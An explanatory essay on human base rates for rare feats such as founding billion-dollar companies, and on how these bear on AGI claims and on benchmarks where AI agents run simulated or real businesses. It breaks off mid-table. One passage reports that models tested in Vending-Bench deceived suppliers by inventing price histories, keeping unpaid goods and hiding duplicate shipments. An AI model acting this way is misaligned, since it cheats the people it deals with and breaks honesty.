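# How rarely people succeed at hard open-ended tasks, and what that means for AI benchmarks

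## What a base rate is and why it matters for claims about AI

In statistics, a base rate is the share of a stated population that reaches a stated outcome. If 200 people take a driving test in one month and 90 of them pass, the base rate is 45%. Base rates matter for claims about AI because several proposed tests of AI require things that few people ever do, such as building a billion-dollar company or beating the stock market. Without knowing how often people succeed at these tasks, it is hard to say what an AI system's success or failure would mean.

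A test of this kind drew wide attention in March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the founder and chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how far off artificial general intelligence (AGI) was. AGI generally means AI as intelligent as humans, but definitions vary, and Fridman used his own, which he called perhaps ridiculous. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he described a system that could do Huang's job, meaning that it could "start, grow, and run a successful technology company" worth more than $1 billion. It would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them and build a team of "some agents, some humans". Fridman suggested it might be five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

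The two men were talking about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that can run on models from several companies. An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or a bank account. For example, an agent can book a tennis court on the club's website instead of just explaining how to reserve one, as a chatbot would.

Fridman then asked whether a system like this could really run a company. Huang thought it possible because "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an agent making a little app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each, after which the business closed. Two billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in $1 billion in sales, but Fridman had asked what the company would be worth. A little later Huang added that "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is zero percent." He therefore thought an agent might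 produce a short-lived hit but not build the company he runs, although Fridman had started from the idea of an AI doing Huang's job.

Kahn (2026) wrote in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that few AI researchers would accept Fridman's definition. His definition is more specific than most and narrower, because building a business may not require the full range of human mental skills.

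### The claim returns in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, wrote on X: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." The full post, which appears in Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), also gives the number of Nvidia chips used to train Astra and the number coming online next. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out his commercial interest in the claim. Huang had been less enthusiastic about such announcements eleven days before his post. He told analysts on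 NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that "for many tasks" one could say AGI was already here, and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point."

By September, the claim that AGI is here no longer included building a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026) noted the omission in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, but mistakenly credited Fridman's definition to Huang. Roytburg also asked Gil Luria, head of technology research at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, whether Astra could build such a company. Luria said it could in theory, but "it's a hypothetical" until somebody sees a billion-dollar business that one person has built with an AI model or that an agent has built alone.

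Gary Marcus, a researcher and critic of the AI industry, complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *"AGI时代"真的来了？* (2026) that Astra met only one or two of Marcus's ten criteria for AGI. Roytburg describes a ten-point list that Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, to make concrete what a well-educated adult can do. One item is writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Hardly any well-educated adults have written one, so skeptics, like enthusiasts, can set tests without accounting for how rarely people pass them.

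### How many people could pass?

Neither Fridman nor Huang asked how many people could pass the test they were discussing. Nearly all adults have never founded a billion-dollar company, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

Fridman's company is an example of a milestone, a real-world achievement that serves as a test. Parents set milestones too, as when they decide that a teenager who has held a weekend job for a year is ready to live away from home. They cannot check directly whether the teenager is responsible, so they use the job, which anyone can check. How good a test this is depends on how strongly keeping a job is linked to being responsible.

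A capability threshold is the level of performance at which someone says an AI system counts as human-level, general or dangerous. People choose where to set it, and a system just below it is much the same as one just above. Fried reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning that the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fridman, in effect, set the threshold for AGI at a single milestone, far above the level most people reach.

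How far the claimed result is above the base rate depends on the claim's wording. Fridman allowed the AI system to have human colleagues. Luria described either one person working with a model or an agent working alone. Huang accepted a company that soon folded. These outcomes are different and would have different base rates, for both people and machines.

A base rate also depends on the population it is calculated over, which is called the reference class. In the driving example, the reference class was everyone who took the test that month, and 45% of them passed. If the district has 3,000 adults without a license, the same 90 passes come to only 3% of them, because most never booked a test. Both percentages are correct, but a learner who wants to know their chance of passing needs the first, while someone planning parking spaces might use the second.

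Claims about AI often omit the reference class. When OpenAI described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, replied, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Information Age, 2026). She was asking for a reference class and an outcome, and a success rate is meaningless without both.

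A more direct way to compare people with machines is to give both the same task. People's measured performance on that task, under stated conditions, is called a human baseline. For example, a supermarket can check whether its self-service checkout is quick by timing a few cashiers on an identical basket of groceries. Kahn reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a similar comparison for AGI, using a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

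Measuring a human baseline for a milestone is usually impossible. Researchers can't give a hundred volunteers equal starting money and ten years to each found a technology company. They can instead count how often people have reached the milestone in the real world, which gives a base rate. Most people who never founded a company never tried to, so a base rate shows little about what people could have done and is weaker evidence than a baseline.

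### An invented town

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 1,000 people each start a business. Ten years later, 350 of the businesses are still open, and one has made its founder rich. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Real company survival figures have their own complications.) What is the human success rate at business in this town?

| Outcome | Among all 10,000 adults | Among the 1,000 who started a business |
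|---|---|---|
| The founder became rich | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| The business lasted ten years | 3.5% | 35% |

All four figures describe the same town, and the largest is 3,500 times the smallest. Changing the population from all adults to founders multiplies the rate by ten, while changing the outcome from riches to survival multiplies it by 350. The choice of outcome matters much more in this town than the choice of population, though people arguing about AI and humans tend to focus on the population.

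Now suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent in the town, each copy starts one business, and one of the businesses makes a fortune. The company could truthfully announce that its AI had done what only one adult in 10,000 manages. But the AI made 1,000 attempts. Its success rate per attempt is the number of successes divided by the number of all attempts, including unreported ones. That rate is 0.1%, the same as for the town's founders.

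It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that AI cannot run a business because one agent's shop closed in its third year. Of the human founders' businesses, 65% closed within ten years, so we should expect a typical founder's business to close in that time, and a rather good founder's might well close too.

The 0.01% also doesn't mean that the other 9,999 adults were incapable of getting rich. Nine thousand never opened a business, perhaps because they liked their jobs or had no savings. The thousand who did chose to, and may have been richer or more confident than their neighbors to begin with. If the whole town had tried, the success rate among founders might have been lower, or conceivably higher, but we can't tell which from the table.

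### Large winners and missing losers

If the founder who got rich made $50 million and each of the other 999 made $20,000, the average would be about $70,000, three and a half times what everyone but that founder made. Statisticians call outcomes like this heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases account for most of the total, so the average is a poor guide to the typical case. Views of home videos are also heavy-tailed, because one clip that spreads around the world can get more views than thousands that only the family watched. By contrast, adding the tallest person in the world to a full stadium would barely change the average height.

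Much of what Fridman's test requires is heavy-tailed, which affects how to interpret Huang's zero percent. Kahn puts Nvidia's value at more than $4 trillion, making it one of the most valuable companies in the world. Among 100,000 people chosen at random, almost certainly none will build a company that size either. Huang may be right that the agents could not do it, but his figure does not distinguish them from people.

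Huang also defended his yes by comparing today with the internet era, when, he said, many companies had such brief successes, mostly with websites no more sophisticated than what OpenClaw could generate now. He is probably right about the websites, but he was thinking of the ones that found users. Other people built equally simple sites that drew no visitors, and because those sites don't come to mind, success looks easier to repeat than it was. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging from the cases that lasted or became famous without counting the failures. It is also why people see a grandmother's forty-year-old mixer and conclude that manufacturers used to build things properly, since the mixers that broke were thrown away.

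In the invented town, a reporter who interviewed the 350 surviving owners might learn that nearly all of them worked long hours, and report that this was why they succeeded. But the 650 owners whose businesses closed may have worked long hours too. Similarly, if the rest of the companies in the internet era could also generate a simple website, that ability cannot be what set the winners apart. Huang partly conceded this when he told Fridman, "I couldn't have predicted any of those companies at the time either".

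Some of the skeptics in September pointed instead to tasks that nearly everyone can do. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, had managed to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he had to watch over it for three hours. An AI system that fails at a chore with a human base rate close to 100% has done worse than almost everyone. We learn very little about how it compares with people if it fails to build a billion-dollar company, because hardly anyone succeeds at that.

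The following sections cover starting companies, putting AI agents in charge of businesses, writing bestsellers, beating index funds and solving open problems in mathematics, and then tests that gave people and AI systems the same task. These cases were chosen because people cite feats like these as signs of advanced AI, and because human records can be counted and compared with AI results.

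## How often people who start companies succeed

Starting a business is fairly common in the United States, but building a very large one is extremely rare. People also call outcomes in between success, such as hiring an employee, staying open for five years or selling the company for a profit. These outcomes can be roughly ordered from common to rare, but the population differs from one to the next.

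### Who starts a business

In an average month of 2025, 0.36% of American adults who did not already own a business started one. Fairlie (2026) calculated this in *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* from a monthly government survey, counting new owners who worked at least 15 hours a week in the business. Someone who cleans houses alone counts the same as someone who opens a factory, and most self-employed owners have no employees. The yearly rate is roughly 2% to 3%, which is only six to eight times the monthly rate rather than twelve, because the same person can start and drop several businesses in a year.

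People also start businesses because they have lost a job, so a high rate of business creation is not always a sign of ambition. The monthly rate rose from 0.31% in 2019 to 0.38% in 2020, while the share of new owners who had not been unemployed before fell from 86.9% to 69.8%. Multiplying the two figures for each year shows that essentially the whole increase came from people who were out of work.

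The share of workers who own a business is much larger when counted over a whole career. *Understanding Self-Employment Trajectories over the Life Course in the United States* (Abramowitz and Joung, 2025) classified the jobs that people described in two long-running national surveys. By age 65, 12.9% of workers had owned a business at some point. Including freelancers, contractors, babysitters and ride-hailing drivers raises the figure to 31.7%.

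Asking people directly gives a higher rate of ownership. *Evolving Entrepreneurship Patterns in the U.S.* (Brummet and Washburn, 2025) reports that about 13% of adults owned a business, professional practice or farm in early 2025, and that just over 16% used to own one. The combined share is more than double the 12.9%, even though many of the adults surveyed were far from 65.

People disagree about what a business is, which probably explains much of the gap. *Business Ownership vs. Self-Employment* (Light and Munk, 2014) used a survey that had followed 7,777 Americans until they were between 46 and 55. When asked to list every business they had owned, respondents left out 68% of the jobs they had earlier called self-employment, even though interviewers had told them to include informal work such as cleaning and gardening.

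More than a third of adults have considered starting a business and then changed their minds, according to *Entrepreneurial Background and the Path to Business Ownership*, a brief from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Most of them had owned a different business or done freelance work at some point.

### Who hires anyone

Tax records allow a stricter count. An American business needs an Employer Identification Number to pay wages, though people also apply for one to do other things, such as open a business bank account. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* for October 2026 lists 501,609 applications. The bureau expects 27,867 of them, or 5.6%, to lead to a business with a payroll within a year.

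Allowing more time adds few businesses. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) projects that 496,443 applications will lead to 39,399 businesses within two years, or 7.9%. These projections come from a statistical model because the outcomes of this year's applications aren't yet known.

Most of these applicants apparently never meant to hire, so 92% is not the share who tried to become employers and failed. Only 38,235 of the February applications gave a date on which the business planned to start paying wages, which is close to the number of businesses the bureau expects to do so.

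Founders who do hire employees start small. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the average new workplace had 2.7 employees in 2021, down from 6.4 in 1996.

### How long businesses last

About 20% of the private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013 closed within a year. About half (50.6%) were still operating after five years and 34.7% after ten, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The risk of closing fell as the businesses aged. Of those that reached their ninth year, about one in thirteen closed during the next year.

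Newer figures are similar. Fairlie puts first-year survival at 77.9% in 2025, and Axios (2025) reported that 51.6% of businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still running five years later. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) puts survival at about one in five after twenty years and around 13% after thirty. The popular saying that nine out of ten new businesses fail is therefore roughly right if "fail" means closing within thirty years, but badly wrong for the first few years.

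The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Entrepreneurship and the U.S. Economy* shows that survival curves look much alike for businesses started in different years, so they make a fairly dependable base rate. The economic conditions that follow a business's start still matter somewhat, and they have little to do with the founder's skill. Rim notes that businesses started in 2018 and 2019 had the best five-year survival on record, perhaps because pandemic loans, government stimulus and cheap credit helped them through. Founders who started in 2022 soon faced higher interest rates and inflation, and Axios reports that an above-average share of their businesses closed within three years.

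Industry matters more to survival. Half of the farming, forestry and fishing businesses started in 2013 lasted ten years, but only 29.1% of those in the information sector, which includes software publishers, did. Hotels and restaurants, despite their reputation for failing, did better than average at 38.2%.

These survival figures count establishments, meaning single workplaces with employees. One firm can own many establishments (Grimoldby, 2026, *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*). When a coffee chain opens a branch, the branch counts as a birth, although no one has founded a company. Fairlie notes that early survival has historically been very similar for establishments and firms, so counting establishments probably does not distort the early figures much. The figures exclude people who work alone.

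### Why survival is not success

Washington State, home of Microsoft and Amazon, had the lowest five-year survival rate of any state in the Axios figures, at 41.1%, while West Virginia had the highest, at 57.6%. The conditions that help a new business stay open are evidently different from those that produce giant companies.

A business can also stay open while its owner does poorly. Light and Munk quote a 2000 study by the economist Barton Hamilton, who found that most entrepreneurs stay in business despite earning less than they would as employees. At the median, they earned 35% less after ten years in business. Hamilton's explanation was that people value the other benefits of working for themselves. That may be true, but a survival table would count all of these owners as survivors without showing their lower earnings.

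A business can close without having failed. The former owners in Brummet and Washburn's survey include people who sold their business or left it, as well as those who shut it down. An owner may retire, take a better job or finish the project the business was set up for. *Redefining Business Success* (2003), by Brian Headd, an economist at the US Small Business Administration, used a government survey of owners and found that about a third of the owners of closed businesses said the business had been successful when it closed.

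Many small-business owners are not trying to build a large company. The typical owner is a plumber, lawyer, shopkeeper or restaurant owner. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) used interviews with people about to start a business and found that few planned to bring a new idea to market. About three-quarters wanted a business small enough to manage themselves or with a few key employees, and about a quarter wanted it to become as large as possible. Many said they wanted to be their own boss or choose their own hours. Light and Munk cite this work as a reason to distinguish small-business owners from entrepreneurs.

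Any base rate of company growth includes many founders who never wanted a big company. As in the invented town, we can't infer from it how many would succeed if they all tried.

Some businesses grow, but the average size of the survivors makes growth look more common than it is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) follows one group of establishments for 23 years. About 569,000 opened, with 4.1 million jobs. By March 2017, about 102,000 were left, with 2.3 million jobs. The average size had tripled, from about 7 employees to nearly 23, while the group had lost almost half its jobs. Part of the rise in the average came from growth, and part may have come from small establishments closing.

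### What founders are paid

Founders who want to build a very large company often look for venture capital, money that professional investors put into young companies in return for shares. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020), Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda estimate that less than 0.5% of the firms born each year in the United States ever raise any. Investors turn down most of the companies they see, so the firms that raise venture capital have already passed a demanding selection.

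*The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, 2010) estimates how much cash founders of US venture-backed companies received when their company went public, was sold or shut down. Almost three-quarters received nothing, though the average was $5.8 million. The estimates are based on about twenty years of records from Sand Hill Econometrics, Woodward's firm.

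Both figures are correct because the payoffs are heavy-tailed. Nearly three-quarters of founders received nothing, so the median was zero, and the rest must have averaged around $22 million to bring the overall average up to $5.8 million. The $22 million average is also misleading, because a few founders received more than $1 billion.

A founder can receive nothing even when somebody buys the company. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which give them the right to get their money back first. If investors put in $20 million and the company sells for $15 million, they can take the full $15 million. Newspapers may still report a $15 million sale, and the founder may still call it a successful exit.

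Hall and Woodward then asked what this gamble was worth to a person who dislikes risk. Founders usually accept a lower salary than they could earn elsewhere, in exchange for shares that may turn out to be worthless. They compared this package with a safe salaried job and calculated its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum a person would accept in place of the gamble. They assumed a fairly ordinary dislike of risk, at which halving someone's spending hurts twice as much as doubling it helps. For that person, the gamble, which paid $5.8 million on average, was worth only slightly more than zero.

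McGrattan and Schulz, who built a database of business owners from US tax records, point out that earlier research relied mostly on household surveys with small samples and top-coded incomes, meaning that any income above some limit is recorded as the limit. Such surveys can describe a typical owner quite well, but they can't be used to measure how much of the total income goes to the few at the top.

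### Experience, skill and luck

Founders of the fastest-growing companies are older than is popularly imagined. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay et al., 2020) used confidential Census Bureau records to identify 2.7 million people who founded companies between 2007 and 2014 that later hired at least one employee. These founders averaged about 42 years old when they started their companies, and those behind the fastest-growing one in a thousand firms averaged 45.

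The popular image is probably due partly to survivorship bias, since founders in their twenties become famous only if they succeed. Fairlie also finds that people aged 20 to 34 were the least likely of any age group to start a business in 2025, at a rate of 0.26% a month.

Azoulay and colleagues found that founders who had worked for at least three years in the narrow industry of their new company were about 85% more likely to have a highly successful one than founders with no such experience. That is a strong effect by the standards of social science, but an 85% increase on a chance of one in a thousand still gives a chance of less than two in a thousand.

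Repeat founders offer another way to separate skill from luck. If success were entirely luck, a founder who had succeeded once would have the same chance as anyone else the next time. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers et al., 2010) tested this with data on venture-backed companies, mostly from the late 1980s and the 1990s, and counted a company as successful if it went public. Founders who had taken a company public had about a 30% chance of doing so again, compared with roughly 20% for first-time founders and for those who had failed before.

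The difference suggests that something about the founder carries over from one company to the next. Gompers and his colleagues found that part of it was skill at entering the right industry at the right time. They also suggest that past success makes later success more likely, because suppliers and customers are more willing to commit to someone they expect to succeed. In that case, some of the extra ten percentage points would reflect reputation rather than ability, and the data cannot fully separate the two.

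Simon Parker later found in *Do Serial Entrepreneurs Run Successively Better-Performing Businesses?* (2013) that founders benefit from earlier ventures but that the benefit fades. Even in the more favorable results from Gompers and colleagues, about 70% of the founders who had already succeeded did not succeed again. The outcome of one company is therefore modest evidence of its founder's skill if the company succeeded, and almost no evidence if it failed.

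The 20% success rate for first-time founders is high compared with the other rates in this section because these founders had all raised venture capital, many of them during a boom when young technology companies could go public unusually easily.

### The chance of a billion-dollar company

The main rates so far look like this when set out together:

| Outcome | Reference class | Rate |
|---|---|---|
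| Has owned a business by age 65 | US workers | 12.9% |
| Starts a business in a given month | Adults who do not own one, 2025 | 0.36% |
| Has a payroll within two years | Applications for an employer number, February 2026 | 7.9% (projected) |
| Open after one year | New establishments, 2025 | 77.9% |
| Open after five years | Establishments born in March 2019 | 51.6% |
| Open after ten years | Establishments born in March 2013 | 34.7% |
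| Raises venture capital | New US firms | Under 0.5% |
| Founder receives money at exit | Venture-backed founders | Just over 25% |

The rows describe different populations, so multiplying down the last column does not give the odds of reaching the bottom row. For example, the founders of a firm that raises venture capital in its second year can sell it before its tenth. Estimating the chance that a firm becomes worth $1 billion, the milestone Fridman chose for AGI, requires a direct count of such companies and of all the firms that might have become one.

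The investor Aileen Lee has counted billion-dollar start-ups twice. No official agency publishes such a count. *Welcome to the Unicorn Club* (2013) found 39 US software companies that had started since 2003 and were worth more than $1 billion. Her 2024 count, also covering about ten years, found 532 venture-backed technology companies.

Newman and Fikri, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, report that more than 476,000 new firms with employees formed in 2021, nearly 5% more than before the pandemic. That implies about 450,000 in a normal year, so about 4.5 million firms had a chance to become one over ten years. A Census Bureau projection gives a similar yearly figure, since 39,399 businesses from one month of applications comes to about 473,000 over a year.

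To turn this into a random adult's lifetime chance of founding such a company, suppose each company has two founders and 4 million Americans turn 18 each year. If the number of founders stays steady from year to year, the chance is the number of people who found such a company in a decade divided by the number who turn 18 in a decade.

| Step | Using the 2013 count | Using the 2024 count |
|---|---|---|
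| Companies worth over $1 billion | 39 | 532 |
| New employer firms in ten years | 4.5 million | 4.5 million |
| **Chance for a new employer firm** | **1 in 115,000** | **1 in 8,500** |
| Founders, at two per company | 78 | 1,064 |
| People turning 18 in ten years | 40 million | 40 million |
| **Lifetime chance for a random adult** | **1 in 510,000** | **1 in 38,000** |

The two counts differ by a factor of almost fourteen, so neither is reliable enough to quote to several decimal places. Some of the difference comes from real growth in the technology industry, and some from very low interest rates around 2021, when investors valued private companies generously. Most of the companies in the later count had not yet gone public or been sold, so their valuations were based on what a few investors had paid for a few shares, and some of these companies would sell for much less today.

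Other errors make the estimate too low. Lee left out companies outside technology, such as restaurant chains and drug developers, and any that took longer than ten years to reach $1 billion. A reasonable estimate is that about one new employer firm in 10,000 reaches $1 billion, but the true rate could be several times higher or ten times lower. The rate will also change if private or public investors change how they value technology companies, even if founders' abilities stay the same.

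The chance for a random adult is also an average over people in very different positions. Immigrants start businesses at twice the rate of people born in the United States, according to Fairlie. The lifetime estimate counts companies started by immigrants who arrived as adults, but divides by the number of Americans turning 18, which leaves those immigrants out. This makes the lifetime chance look somewhat higher than it is.

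Counting only firms that raise venture capital changes the estimate much more. If fewer than 0.5% of new firms raise it, then at most 2,250 of each year's 450,000 do. The 2024 count averages 53 billion-dollar companies a year, all venture-backed, so a venture-backed firm has at least a 2% chance of becoming one, about 200 times the chance for new employer firms in general.

The chance of success also depends on the time allowed. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, and based on the 2024 count, about 106 of them a year found a company that will be worth $1 billion within a decade or so. A randomly chosen adult therefore has about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of founding one this year.

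## What happened when AI agents ran businesses

Several research groups have given AI agents businesses to run, all far smaller than Fridman's billion-dollar company. Some of these businesses were simulated, while others sold real goods to real customers. The best agents made money in the simulations. Results with real money have been more mixed, and every business in the most recent test lost money.

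### A vending machine for a year

The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. The agent looks for suppliers on the internet, orders stock by email, moves the goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the money in the bank at the end.

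Suppliers cause much of the difficulty. Some quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing to a deal, and even trusted ones can go out of business. Customers also demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so an agent can also fail by losing track of its plans.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026, averaging $15,515 over five runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had $11,182. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then took second place with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

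Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times the $15,515 result. The research group Epoch AI, which reports this estimate, concludes that even the top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But the $63,000 is an estimate of what someone could earn, and no person earned it.

The human score on the original Vending-Bench is much lower, at $844, according to the technology firm IntuitionLabs, which says that leading models of 2025 beat it by thousands of dollars. The original test had easier suppliers and different scoring, so we can't compare $844 directly with Astra's result. Even so, the $63,000 human figure is about 75 times as large, and which of the two someone relies on would determine whether they conclude that AI agents run vending machines far better or far worse than people do.

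The score also doesn't measure how an agent made its money. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in late September deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A human shopkeeper could also raise a year's profit by deceiving suppliers, at least until they noticed.

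### Companies with a million dollars

Running a software company involves many more decisions than running a vending machine. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a subscription business called NovaMind, which starts with $1 million and no customers. An agent runs it for 500 simulated days, and its score is the cash left at the end. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

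Each simulated week, the agent can change prices, buy advertising, fund product development, add computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. It does this by writing programs that use 34 tools and search the company's records. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from who subscribes, who cancels and what people post on a simulated social network. Rival companies keep improving their products, and customers' tastes drift. Most spending reduces the bank balance at once, but the revenue it brings in may arrive weeks later.

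Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each and ranked them by their best run. Claude Fable 5 came first with $12.6 million, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Each of the other 13 models finished all three runs with less money than it had been given.

Reporting the best of three runs makes the models look more reliable than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, both around day 190. If those runs count as zero, its average is $3.8 million, a third of the reported figure. Across all the models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The three models whose best runs finished above $1 million each went bankrupt at least once, so between three and five of the 48 runs can have finished above that, a success rate of 6% to 10%.

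All 16 models also finished below the rule-based baseline, a fixed program that follows simple rules and uses no language model. The program for NovaMind made $15.8 million. It set its prices on the first day and never changed them. It spent $6,000 a day improving the product for a single group of customers and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to that group. It adjusted capacity to recent use, but did no market research, ignored social media and never negotiated.

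The models did less badly than the comparison suggests, because Chen and colleagues used a search to choose the program's rules. They tried 24 combinations of settings, each for the full 500 days, and kept the one that made the most money. The search used the same random seed (the number that fixes a simulator's chance events) as the agents' runs, so it picked rules that suited the particular world in which the agents would be tested. The program also bought its advertising in the channel that worked best for its chosen group, which it looked up in the simulator's own table. The agents could not see that table and had to work out the best channel from their sales records.

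The baseline had the advantage of 24 tries in the same world and one answer known in advance, so a simple program might not beat the models in a world that nobody had searched beforehand. Its result does show that a simple plan, followed steadily, could make a lot of money in this world, and that none of the models found a better one.

Both the program and the models made far less than the $2.2 billion that Chen and colleagues loosely estimate as the most a company could make, though they warn that no strategy has been shown to reach it. The software around the model also affected the scores. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse inside their makers' own coding tools than in the simple setup used for the main results.

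### When the rules came fourth

A second simulation produced a different ranking. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight companies each started with $500,000 and competed for the same customers for 500 simulated days. The study tested eight models and a rule-based company that replaced each model in turn. Each company's score was its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its starting value.

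GPT-6 Astra came first, with an average gain of about $117,000, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max with $8,000. The rule-based company came fourth with an average loss of $47,000, and the other five models lost more. Of the 216 company results, 145 were losses, though only 16 companies went bankrupt.

In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's best run earned less than the rules did, but in CEO Arena the model beat the rules by about $146,000 on average. The tests differ in too many ways to say exactly why. Yan and colleagues also chose their rules with a search, but they ran it separately, over 75 simulated worlds, and with nine companies in the market instead of eight. They then averaged each competitor's results over 24 outcomes, using three random seeds, instead of reporting its best result.

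*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) has a rule-based baseline that is easier to interpret, because it used only information available to the agents. The benchmark simulates a coffee supply chain with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. Each tested model ran one roaster for 90 days, starting with $7,000 in cash and a little stock, while another model ran the other five firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 over three runs, about five times as much as the baseline. GPT-6 Astra was close behind with $14,369, and three of the eight models earned less than the baseline.

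The four simulations are easier to compare side by side:

| Simulation | Best model's result | How the result was counted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 in the bank | Average of five runs | $63,000, estimated for a strong strategy |
| CEO-Bench | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million in cash | Best of three runs | $15.8 million, best of 24 sets of rules |
| CEO Arena | GPT-6 Astra, $117,000 gain | Average of 24 results | $47,000 loss, rules from a separate search |
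| CoffeeBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5, $15,925 profit | Average of three runs | $3,163 profit, rules with no hidden information |

The last column contains no measured human result. Chen and colleagues describe their agents as "facing the same challenges as a human CEO", but they compared them with a program. Yan and colleagues and Sugiura and colleagues did the same. The most recent of these results suggest that the best models now run a simulated business better than simple rules do, but they don't show whether an experienced shopkeeper, or a person who has never run a business, would do better than the models. Finding out would require a human baseline, and a later section describes how researchers obtain one.

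### Office shops and a café

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved from simulations to a real shop with Project Vend. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, managing stock, prices and customers' orders. Anthropic considered this a good preliminary test because the business is fairly straightforward. According to IntuitionLabs, the shop lost money at first because of an ill-judged discount scheme and other errors.

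The shop has apparently improved a great deal since then. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He may be right about a vending machine, which leaves limited room for exceptional performance, but he helped build the system, and nobody had a person run a second machine in the same office for comparison.

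Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines that the company had installed by then in the offices of AI companies and related firms. AI agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Fortune describes the idea as letting an agent run a business with no human input, but these agents could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and with physical tasks such as restocking. That seems reasonable, since a human owner might also pay someone to fill the machine. The location was probably a bigger advantage. Office workers walk past the machine every day, so the agent did not have to find customers.

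Andon Labs signed a lease in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run a café, which had to attract its own customers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported favorably on the first two weeks. But two weeks is a poor guide to a café's future, and the AI manager would have drawn curious visitors. A busy café can also lose money after rent and wages. Still, Petersson told Fortune that agents were by then hiring staff, managing supply chains and passing government labor inspections. The simulations had tested agents on supply chains, but none involved hiring people or satisfying an inspector.

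### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs had chosen the office shops and the café itself, but in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, the agents had to come up with the business ideas. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), every business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could create other agents to help, but they could not contact strangers to make a sale. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

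All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
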